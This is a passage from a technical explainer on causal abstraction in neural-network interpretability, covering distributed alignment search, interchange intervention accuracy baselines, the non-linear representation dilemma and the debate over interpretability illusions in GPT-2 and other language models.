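Doing nothing scores so well because the answer shouldn't change in half of the pairs. If we keep only pairs whose source and base differ in $B_1$, doing nothing scores 0 and $h_1$ alone scores 1/2.

The other pairs are still useful because they can show that a swap disturbs something it shouldn't. If the source's first pair is (0, 1) and the base's is (1, 0), then $B_1$ is "different" in both, so the answer should not change. But copying $h_1$ alone turns off the only active unit, and the network behaves as if the pair matched.

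Sources also need to differ from bases in the variables that aren't under test. If we copy all four hidden units, which is whole-state patching, the network gives the source's answer. This would earn a perfect score if the second pairs of base and source always had the same relation, even though it doesn't separate $B_1$ from $B_2$. With uniformly random inputs, it scores 1/2.

| State copied from the source | IIA on all pairs | IIA on pairs that differ in $B_1$ |
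|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $h_1$ only | 11/16 | 1/2 |
| all four hidden units | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| nothing | 1/2 | 0 |

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is hard to interpret without the scores for swapping nothing and swapping everything on the same input pairs. When a search procedure has picked the alignment, it also helps to report the scores for a random alignment of the same size and for the same search on an untrained network, along with the best score for a rival algorithm. Mueller and colleagues fix the source input for every base input in their benchmark because the choice of sources largely defines the task.

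### Learning the alignment

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance where a variable is, and there are too many groups of neurons to try them all. The Stanford AI Lab tutorial describes narrowing the search with probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable's value from the activations. This search still assumes that each variable has its own neurons.

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to solve both problems. DAS uses gradient descent, the method used to train networks, to search for the variable along any direction in activation space.

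Write the activations at one site as a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers. DAS learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates or reflects the vector without changing its length, and whose inverse is its transpose $R^\top$. The researcher chooses how many of the rotated coordinates, $k$, should stand for the variable. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps those $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The swap is then

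$$h' = R^\top\big[(I-P)Rh_b + PRh_s\big],$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the vectors for the base and the source, and $I$ is the identity matrix. In words, we rotate both vectors, take the $k$ chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotate the result back.

The edit that moved the rotated AND model's neurons to (1.28, 0.60) was a swap of this kind, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. We already knew the angle for that edit, but DAS has to find it.

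For each training pair, the high-level model computes the answer $a_{b,s}$ that should follow the swap. The network, run onward from $h'$, gives a probability to every possible answer. DAS adjusts $R$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R(a_{b,s} \mid b, s),$$

which is large when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability. IIA itself would be a poor training target because it only changes when an answer flips, while the loss changes smoothly with $R$.

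DAS changes only the alignment and keeps the network's weights and the high-level model frozen. The training step that repaired the AND network had a similar objective, but it changed the network to fit the algorithm. A powerful enough search for an alignment can find directions that steer the output but that the network doesn't normally use. The researcher still has to choose the site and $k$, and there may be no rotation that isolates a variable the network encodes non-linearly.

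### The original results

Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. Each object was a random vector, and the network was also perfectly accurate on vectors that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't have been using a lookup table.

For the algorithm that stores both equality relations, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, which had 16 neurons, with 8 rotated coordinates for each relation. A single coordinate per relation was enough for 0.88, and two gave 0.97. The best scores in the second and third layers were 0.67 and 0.53, even in a network with 32 neurons per layer. The network seems to keep the two relations separate only early on. (These are scores on the training pairs, from the best of three runs.)

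Alignments to whole neurons did much worse. The best one found by searching over groups of neighbouring neurons scored 0.60, but the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one scored 0.73, so the search wasn't exhaustive. The 0.60 may also be unreliable, because the paper lists the same nine search scores for this task and for an unrelated language task, which looks like a copying error.

The researchers also tried an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. This algorithm also solves the task, but its best IIA was 0.55, close to the 0.50 expected by chance.

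They then tested whether the part of the state that holds "the first pair matches" was just a record of the two objects. They froze the learned rotation and trained a second one inside that part to look for the first object's identity. The result was 0.51, which suggests that the network stores the relation and not the objects.

The same check had a different outcome on the language task. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car", and a negation reverses the direction. DAS found a perfect alignment with an algorithm that stores whether there is a negation and whether one word implies the other. But the part of the state aligned with the second variable split into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up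 to 0.98. The state held the two words, so a perfect IIA for "one word implies the other" didn't mean BERT had already worked out the relation at that point.

DAS could also raise IIA on untrained networks that solved hierarchical equality only at chance. It failed when the hidden layer was small but succeeded once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Geiger and colleagues treat this test as a check that DAS can't build new behaviour out of random structure. The claim holds for their small networks, but the higher scores in the larger ones are a reason to run the same baseline whenever the hidden layer is wide.

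### Alpaca and the price brackets

Choosing $k$ becomes expensive in large models, since a layer of 1,024 neurons allows 1,024 choices. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, developed Boundless DAS, which learns the number of coordinates together with the rotation. It gives rotated coordinate $i$ the weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right),$$

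where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the learned boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ and close to 0 outside them. During training, a swap mixes $m_i$ of the source's value with $1 - m_i$ of the base's. As $\beta$ shrinks, the boundaries sharpen, and for the final test every weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

Wu and colleagues used this on Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that follows instructions. The prompt gave a lower and an upper price and asked for "yes" only if a third amount fell between them. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task:

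| What the algorithm stores | IIA with a random rotation (approximate) | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper price | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint between the two prices | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The two prices as one interval | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against the two prices. The gap between the algorithms' scores is better evidence for this than the scores themselves, because even the rejected algorithms score about 0.7. Every score is also inflated, because it is the best over seven layers, many token positions and three training runs. The score of 0.90 can exceed Alpaca's own accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a wrong answer.

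The most persuasive evidence comes from reusing an alignment without retraining it. One alignment, trained on prices between $5.49 and $8.49, scored 0.94, and then 0.95 on prices between $2.51 and $5.51. Other alignments still scored 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text or when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

An untrained network of the same design failed this kind of test. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of at most 0.69 on it, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. When Wu and colleagues applied the same alignment to the changed prompts, IIA fell to 0.

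Boundless DAS removes the search over $k$, but the researcher still has to train it separately at each layer and token position. *PLOT* (2026) aims to reduce this training by narrowing down the likely sites with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections with the least total mismatch.

### A common benchmark

Early papers used their own tasks and input pairs, which made their scores hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) standardises the tasks and pairs for four language models with at most 8 billion parameters. In one of its two tracks, researchers propose where a variable is located and how to pick it out from the state there. Mueller and colleagues then score the proposal on a private test set, mostly by IIA.

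In one task the model adds two-digit numbers, and the variable is the carry. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, a successful swap removes the carry and changes the answer from 42 to 32. Two other tasks use multiple-choice questions, one about trivial facts on the colours of objects and the other about school science. The hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. The source can differ from the base in the position, the letters, or both. When both differ, swapping the position should produce the letter that the base has at the source's position.

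The table gives the best IIA across layers, in per cent. The DAS and whole-state scores come from the benchmark itself. The rest come from Muratore and Mathis, who introduce PSI, the method described below.

| Variable | Model | Random directions | Whole state | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, colour questions | Gemma-2 2B | 33 | 77 | 93 | 92 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 33 | 68 | 91 | 91 |
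| | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 33 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Position, science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 33 | 74 | 88 | 89 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 33 | 72 | 84 | 92 |
| Carried one | Gemma-2 2B | 26 | 35 | 35 | 46 |
| | Llama-3.1 8B | 26 | 45 | 65 | 64 |

The random scores are about what we would expect from swapping nothing. For position, the right answer stays the same with only one of the three kinds of source, the kind that changes just the letters. For the carry, the right answer always changes with half of the sources. The other half are random, and the right answer changes with about half of those, so swapping nothing is right about a quarter of the time.

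DAS clearly improves on whole-state patching for position, except on Qwen, where whole-state patching already scores 99. The table leaves out another variable, the answer letter. Whole-state patching scores 99 or 100 on it at the best layer, presumably because copying the final state late in the network also copies the source's answer.

Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was the strongest method overall, which isn't surprising, since it was the only one that used the high-level model to learn its directions. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of features without supervision, did no better than selecting ordinary neurons.

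The carry results are weak for every method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may encode it non-linearly. The carry scores also differ between versions of their paper. The table uses the latest scores, which Muratore and Mathis were able to reproduce.

Newer methods have caught up with DAS on parts of the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear projections, although only one team entered this track. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) presents a method that learns its features without supervision. The method beat DAS at locating the continent of a city, and on Llama it came within two points of DAS on the other tasks tested.

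In PSI, from November 2026, the researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them. The expected answer comes from the network's own response to the source, so the researcher doesn't need a runnable algorithm. PSI leads DAS in several rows of the table, but it also had more training data. Muratore and Mathis found the two methods about equally good when data and training were equal.

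In the training pairs, varied sources mattered more than careful pairing. For position on the colour questions, shuffling which source went with which base lowered the score by at most 1.3 points, while drawing the sources from a less varied set lowered it by 5.6.

Another of their experiments shows a weakness in the benchmark, which leaves out every example that the model gets wrong. A description of how Gemma works should cover its mistakes too. They trained one set of directions on correct answers to the science questions and another on Gemma's own answers, including its mistakes. When Gemma had answered the source question wrongly, swaps along the second set reproduced its answer 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the first. Yet the first set scored slightly higher on the benchmark, 71.5 against 70.0.

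Muratore and Mathis also changed the labels on the colour questions from letters to digits, without retraining. Swapping from a question with digits into one with letters still worked on more than 92% of pairs. Swapping from letters into digits worked on fewer than half, even though Gemma answers 95% of the questions with digits correctly. DAS showed the same pattern. The directions hold the position of the answer for both kinds of label, but Gemma must also be using something else with digits, so the two-step description is incomplete for those questions.

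## Deciding which translations of the network's states to allow

DAS tries only rotations and reflections of a network's state. If Llama encodes the carried one in a way that no rotation can isolate, DAS will score poorly however long it trains. Researchers can allow more kinds of translation, but each kind they add makes it easier for a wrong description to pass. With no limit, almost every description passes. Philosophers ran into this problem long before anyone tried to interpret a trained network.

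### Rocks and walls

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states and change in the matching order. By 1988 he had concluded that this condition rules out almost nothing. Suppose a machine alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock lies in a field for four seconds. The rock is never in the same physical state twice, because its temperature drifts and its atoms move. If we map its states in the first and third seconds to A and those in the second and fourth to B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. We could map the rock's states to any other sequence in the same way. In 1992 John Searle argued that, on the standard definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it has the same structure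 as the program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these mappings cover only what the rock happened to do. A system that really runs a program would also have made the right transitions from states it never entered. Chalmers showed that this requirement isn't enough by itself, since a rock with a clock and a dial can meet it for simple automata (machines that step from one state to the next). So he turned to automata whose state is a list of values. Each value needs its own part of the physical system. These parts must affect one another as the values do, and an ordinary rock has no parts that interact like a word processor's variables.

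Constructive abstraction similarly requires each high-level variable to have its own group of neurons. But trained networks spread their variables over many neurons, so researchers translate the state first and then look for separate parts. Because the translation determines what the parts are, this restores much of the freedom that Chalmers had removed.

### How a translation can fit any algorithm

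Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the translation, the test is empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same state at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
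3. At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it without a tie.
4. The algorithm fits inside the network. Each variable can have its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and every layer has a neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the same task has a translation under which it passes every interchange intervention, including those with several sources or nested swaps.

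The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1. The third can fail in theory for models with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

The proof builds the translation layer by layer. Because we can list the inputs, we can also list the states they produce. We can give each state its own number and choose a translation that writes this number into every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole state, the input that produced it, and the high-level variable's value on that input.

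Suppose the layer has two coordinates, the first of which stands for the variable. The base state is numbered 17 and the source state 42, so they translate to (17, 17) and (42, 42). The swap produces (42, 17). No input leads to this pair, so we are free to choose which network state it translates back to. The pair identifies both the base and the source, so we can work out the algorithm's answer from it. If that answer is False, we pick an unused state from which the network outputs False. We never run out of such states, because a state that clearly leads to False has uncountably many close neighbours that do too.

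A translation built this way already contains the algorithm's answer to every swap. The network only has to output True or False when it receives a suitable state, which any network that solves the task can do.

The theorem is less sweeping than "every network implements every algorithm" suggests. The algorithm must give the same outputs as the network on ordinary inputs, so a network that adds numbers doesn't turn out to play chess. The proof also gives no way to learn the translation from a sample of inputs, and no reason to expect a learned translation to work on inputs outside the sample. Sutter and colleagues compare it to extreme overfitting. And it doesn't apply to rotations, which are far too rigid to write serial numbers into every coordinate. (Computers round activations, so a real layer has finitely many states, but it usually has far more than a test needs.)

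### What happens when researchers train such translations

Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find translations like these by running DAS with a reversible residual network in place of the rotation. Each step of this small network splits the vector in half and adds a function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function reverses the step. The function can be non-linear, and adding more steps allows more complicated translations.

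The first test used a three-layer network that was over 99% accurate on hierarchical equality. Alignments to whole neurons generally scored lowest. With rotations, the two equality relations were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, as in the original DAS work. Using a ten-step reversible network as the alignment map removed this difference and gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The earlier finding that the network keeps the two relations separate only early on therefore depends on allowing only rotations.

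The most complex translation reached an IIA of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. Guessing would give about 50%.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers knew. The task was to compute "($a$ and $b$) or ($b$ and $c$)", where each letter records whether a pair of objects matches. This is equivalent to "$b$ and ($a$ or $c$)", so there are two natural algorithms. One stores "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$", and the other stores "$b$" and "$a$ or $c$". The researchers trained one network to use each algorithm, with much the same method that repaired the small AND network, and then tested both algorithms on both networks. These are the results for the second layer:

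| What the network learned to store | What the tested algorithm stores | IIA with whole neurons or a rotation | IIA with a reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$a$ and $b$", "$b$ and $c$" | the same | 1 | about 1 |
| "$a$ and $b$", "$b$ and $c$" | "$b$", "$a$ or $c$" | about 0.75 | about 1 |
| "$b$", "$a$ or $c$" | the same | 1 | 1 |
| "$b$", "$a$ or $c$" | "$a$ and $b$", "$b$ and $c$" | about 0.65 | 1 |

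We can tell which algorithm each network learned by translating its states with rotations, but not with the reversible network. However, training had assigned each variable to particular neurons, which made the variables easy to find with a rotation. The result doesn't establish that rotations would work as well on a network trained without such assignments.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. A typical prompt introduces two friends, Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", for which the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm under test has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The experiments used four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

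Sutter and colleagues aligned the algorithm with all four models, although only the two larger ones learn the task. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. It was somewhat worse for the trained 31M and 70M models, perhaps because their states concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to extract. The 410M model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-step translation gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

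### Passing on a task the network fails

These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained Pythia model gives wrong answers even without interventions, so the algorithm can't be an exact abstraction of it under any translation. IIA doesn't detect this because it measures only outputs after a swap. A swap between two different inputs usually creates a state that the model would not reach by itself, and training adjusts the translation until that state leads to the right output.

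Researchers can easily check for this by including pairs in which the source is identical to the base, or by reporting ordinary accuracy next to IIA. With identical pairs, the swap changes nothing under any reversible translation, so the network's own mistakes remain. An IIA well above the network's accuracy suggests that the translation is doing part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA sometimes exceeds the model's accuracy with rotations too, so the check is also useful for DAS. Testing on new inputs also helps. When their test sentences used new names, no translation they trained could align the untrained 410M model, while the trained model still aligned perfectly.

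No translation worked for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with the reversible network. The theorem guarantees a perfect translation if its assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure. They found no two inputs with the same state among 1.28 million samples, so the network had not lost the first object's identity. The translation could memorise 1,000 swaps, reaching an IIA above 99% on them, but it lacked the capacity to fit the full training set of 1.28 million swaps, where IIA didn't exceed 55%.

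Measurements of the hidden states suggest why. Among the raw inputs, the closest two that differ in at least one equality relation are about twice as far apart as the closest two that agree on both. By the third layer, this ratio is about 45. The network has squeezed together inputs that agree on both relations, so only tiny differences between their states still carry information about the first object's identity. A translation would have to magnify these differences greatly to use them.

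*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites these experiments as evidence that the theorem's translations are strikingly hard to find. The experiments support this for the first-object algorithm, but the reversible network scored almost perfectly for the two algorithms that store equality relations. Limiting a translation's capacity can still rule out some wrong descriptions, though nobody knows in advance which ones.

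### Allowing only linear translations

The simplest response is to allow only rotations, or linear maps more generally. There is reason to expect this to work, because most parts of a network begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, and a weighted sum can directly read off a variable that lies along some direction in the state. Researchers have used linear methods to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks.

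Some apparent exceptions have turned out to be linear. One group trained a language model on moves from the board game Othello and concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. Others later found a linear representation by describing each square as "mine" or "theirs" instead of black or white, which showed that the first group had looked for the wrong high-level variables.

Other exceptions are real, such as one that Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Suppose the symbol A adds 1 along its direction if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second. A value of 1.1 then means that A came both first and second. With a rotation, we can copy the whole value from another input, but we can't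 replace the second symbol without changing the first, because separating the digits is a non-linear operation.

It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Newer work has found many curved representations, and some researchers take these as evidence against linearity.

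Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations over questions with the same answer. The averages for the seven days lie in order around a loop. Months also form a loop, while letters and ages form open curves.

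They then moved the model's state from one answer to another in small steps. When the state followed the curve, the output passed through the days in order. When it followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far from the model's normal ones along straight lines as along curves. For weekdays, the scores were 0.93 for the straight line and 0.34 for the curve, and for ages they were 13.49 and 5.21. The researchers also searched for activations that would move the outputs smoothly from one answer to the next, and these roughly traced the same curves.

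*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a language model whose predictions follow a bell curve. Pushing the model's state in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700 made its predictions far too spread out by the time the mean reached 500.

These experiments are strong evidence against steering a model along straight lines, but much weaker evidence against DAS. A circle lies in a plane, and DAS can copy both coordinates of that plane. If the source is a real input, the copied point is on the circle, so the swap never lands in the empty middle. A curve that bends through more dimensions needs more coordinates, but the same reasoning applies. The digits example is different because two variables share one direction, and no rotation of the coordinates separates them.

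The carried one remains the most plausible case of rotations falling short in a large model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) controlled it in Llama with a slightly more flexible linear translation but concluded that the match was spurious, which also means that a linear translation can pass for the wrong reason. *MetaSteer* (2026) finds that the degree of linearity varies across steered concepts.

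Linearity is a reasonable default, but researchers should check it for each variable. If a rotation fails to find a variable, the network may lack it or may encode it in another way. Success with a rotation is better evidence that the network encodes the variable than success with a reversible network as the translation, because a rotation can do much less of the computation itself.

### Counting the cost of complexity

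Another response is to allow complicated translations but set stricter requirements for them. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, the small models that read a variable's value from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information that the network uses, while a powerful one may itself compute the variable from whatever the activations contain.

That argument produced several proposed solutions, none of which became the agreed standard. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels to measure how much it can memorise. Others plotted a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or measured how compactly a probe and its errors could describe the data.

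Plotting accuracy against complexity shows that simpler translations became sufficient as the 410M Pythia model learned the task. Eight-step translations worked throughout training, but one-step and two-step translations reached a perfect score only later on. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their score rose along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues (2025) say that this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't justify it formally.

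The plot doesn't determine how complex a translation to allow. If a rotation scores 0.90 and a two-step translation scores 1, the extra 0.10 could come from a non-linear encoding in the network or from computation the translation itself performs. The choice also depends on how we measure complexity, since a map that takes one step in one family of translations may take many in another. An untrained network is a useful baseline, because a translation that scores as well on random weights as on trained ones provides no evidence that training produced the algorithm.

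A limit can also target a specific kind of abuse. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps in both directions between a network's states and a simpler representation, and doesn't allow either map to lengthen a vector. A rule like this would prevent a translation from magnifying differences as tiny as those that preserve the first object's identity. But it would also exclude a real variable that the network itself magnifies in a later layer.

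### A circuit that stores the answer early

Some philosophers would restrict translations by asking which parts of a system really represent something. A good test for this idea is the circuit Geiger, Harding and Icard call $\mathcal{M}^*$, in which the idle variable $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches and $D_2$ already holds the final answer.

The table shows how its values translate into those of the equality circuit:

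| First pair | Second pair | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| different | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

$B_2$ always records whether the second pair matches, as it should. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is False. If we set $B_1$ to 0 in the equality circuit, both stored answers are 0 and the output becomes True. To make the same change in $\mathcal{M}^*$, we move from the second row to the fourth by changing $D_1$ from 1 to 0 and $D_2$ from 0 to 1. The output becomes True, as predicted.

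But $D_2$ is the final answer, so the edit produced the predicted output by writing it into the circuit, much as the translation in the theorem does. Changing $D_1$ alone would have had no effect. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact transformation guarantees agreement under corresponding interventions but doesn't specify where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. In $\mathcal{M}^*$, no single variable holds $B_2$.

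Allowing only linear translations would exclude this one, because $B_2$ is 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both 0 or both 1, and 0 otherwise, and no weighted sum of $D_1$ and $D_2$ gives those values.

A theory of representation may give a better reason to exclude it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* uses three criteria. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can sometimes misrepresent the property. $D_1$ carries information about the first pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the system also uses this information, if we identify the representation with the whole operation that sets $B_1$, including the rewriting of $D_2$. This seems too generous, because the circuit gets the information it uses about the first pair directly from the inputs and never from $D_1$.

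The third criterion raises a problem even for ordinary networks. A network might follow the equality circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. A slightly different algorithm, with that exception written in, describes the network perfectly, and according to that algorithm there is no mistake. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler and less accurate description. The theory of causal abstraction gives no reason for this preference, so it has to come from what we want the description for.

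### Accepting the weak definition

Geiger, Harding and Icard draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They are inclined to allow any translation in their definition of implementation, however complicated, which means that $\mathcal{M}^*$ does implement the equality circuit. Their defence, which is sufficient if we care only about control, is that the translation gives us perfect control over every variable in the algorithm and lets us set one without disturbing the others.

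But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. On their view, when we feel that $\mathcal{M}^*$ doesn't really implement the equality circuit, we are reacting to a bad explanation. We almost always want to know what a system will do with new inputs, after more training, or on a task whose boundaries nobody has spelled out, not just how it handles one fixed list of inputs.

This position is consistent, but it makes the word "implements" mean very little. If we allow every translation, then under the theorem's assumptions the claim that a network implements an algorithm adds nothing to the claim that the two give the same outputs. The appeal to control is also weaker than it looks, because an engineer building the theorem's translation must already know the algorithm's answer for every swap and a network state that produces each answer. With that knowledge, they could force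 any output they liked without referring to the algorithm.

Requiring a translation to predict behavior on new inputs separates good translations from bad ones more effectively. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can say whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows pointing up and down replace the faces, provided the child can tell the arrows apart. A translation that looks up known inputs gives us no reason to expect this, because it has no entry for arrows.

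Some evidence suggests that simple translations pass this test in language models. In 2025 Huang and colleagues used only linear translations to locate the variables in tasks such as checking whether a price falls between two others. Those variables helped them predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the task changed in ways that shouldn't matter, such as when the prices were in Turkish lira.

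## Checking that a successful swap reflects the network's own computation

A rotation can't memorise an answer for every swap, but it can still find a direction that changes the output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. An example with two numbers shows how.

Suppose a language model's state at the subject of a sentence has only two coordinates. The first, $g$, is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and nothing later in the model depends on it. The second, $n$, controls the verb, which is plural if $n$ is above 0 and singular otherwise. Every subject in the test is singular, so $n$ is always −0.5.

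Now take an absurd algorithm, which stores the subject's gender and makes the verb plural if the subject is feminine. With "the man" as the base and "the woman" as the source, the states are (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5), which differ by (2, 0). Copying the whole state leaves $n$ at −0.5, so the verb stays singular and the algorithm's prediction fails. But the difference is also the sum of two diagonal parts:

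$$(2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, -1).$$

A swap along the first diagonal adds only (1, 1). The state becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb turns plural, as the algorithm predicts. The swap leaves out the other part, which would have brought $n$ back down.

The reverse swap, from "the man" into "the woman", adds (−1, −1) and the verb stays singular, again as the algorithm predicts. The diagonal is one of the original axes rotated by 45 degrees, so DAS, which trains a rotation to produce the predicted answers, could easily find it. The algorithm fails only when both subjects are feminine, because that swap changes nothing but the algorithm still predicts a plural verb. Testing only pairs that differ in gender will miss this failure.

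### A direction made of two useless halves

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this kind of result an interpretability illusion. The illusion requires a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly differs between the inputs. In the example, $g$ is disconnected and $n$ is dormant. A swap along either one leaves the output unchanged, but a swap along their sum uses the difference in $g$ to change $n$.

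Makelov and colleagues' smallest network copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units with the values $(x, 0, x)$, and it outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping $h_3$ changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping along $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5, although $h_1$ has no effect on the output and $h_2$ is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues admit that calling this direction "illusory" is arbitrary in a network this simple, because rotating the hidden units can make it the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

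Their main experiment used GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Some attention heads in layers 7 and 8, which move information between words, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8, which processes each word's state separately, seemed to contribute very little. Its 3,072 hidden activations feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output.

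Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

| What the swap copies | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
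|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The three swaps have broadly similar effects in the residual stream. In the MLP, swapping one direction has a large effect, while swapping the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the direction's success can't depend on anything the MLP learned.

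The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two real signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the swap separates them. In the two-number example, these would be the two diagonals. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly. They also expect a direction like this in nearly every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along, and it would be surprising if all of those layers took part in the task.

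The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL with swaps that changed facts, for example by making the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These swaps were nearly equivalent to a known method of editing a fact by changing an MLP's weights. That would explain why such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

### Illusion or ordinary geometry

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), DAS developers Wu, Geiger and colleagues object to the word "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent things and argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good explanations.

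The test deletes the disconnected part of a direction and repeats the swap. Wu and colleagues apply it to $h_3$ in the copying network, the unit that both sides consider correct. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, which affects the output, and $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, which doesn't. Swapping along only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so the test makes $h_3$ look like an illusion.

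This result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues leave the shortened vector at its reduced length, but a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does. With length 1, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the loss larger, which seems to be a mistake.) But the illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$ then passes too, because deleting its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector as for $h_3$. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in a network with only one output number, though it can be informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

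More broadly, they are right that finding a disconnected part isn't enough to reject a direction. The directions along which inputs make a network's state vary need not be perpendicular to the directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually have some disconnected part.

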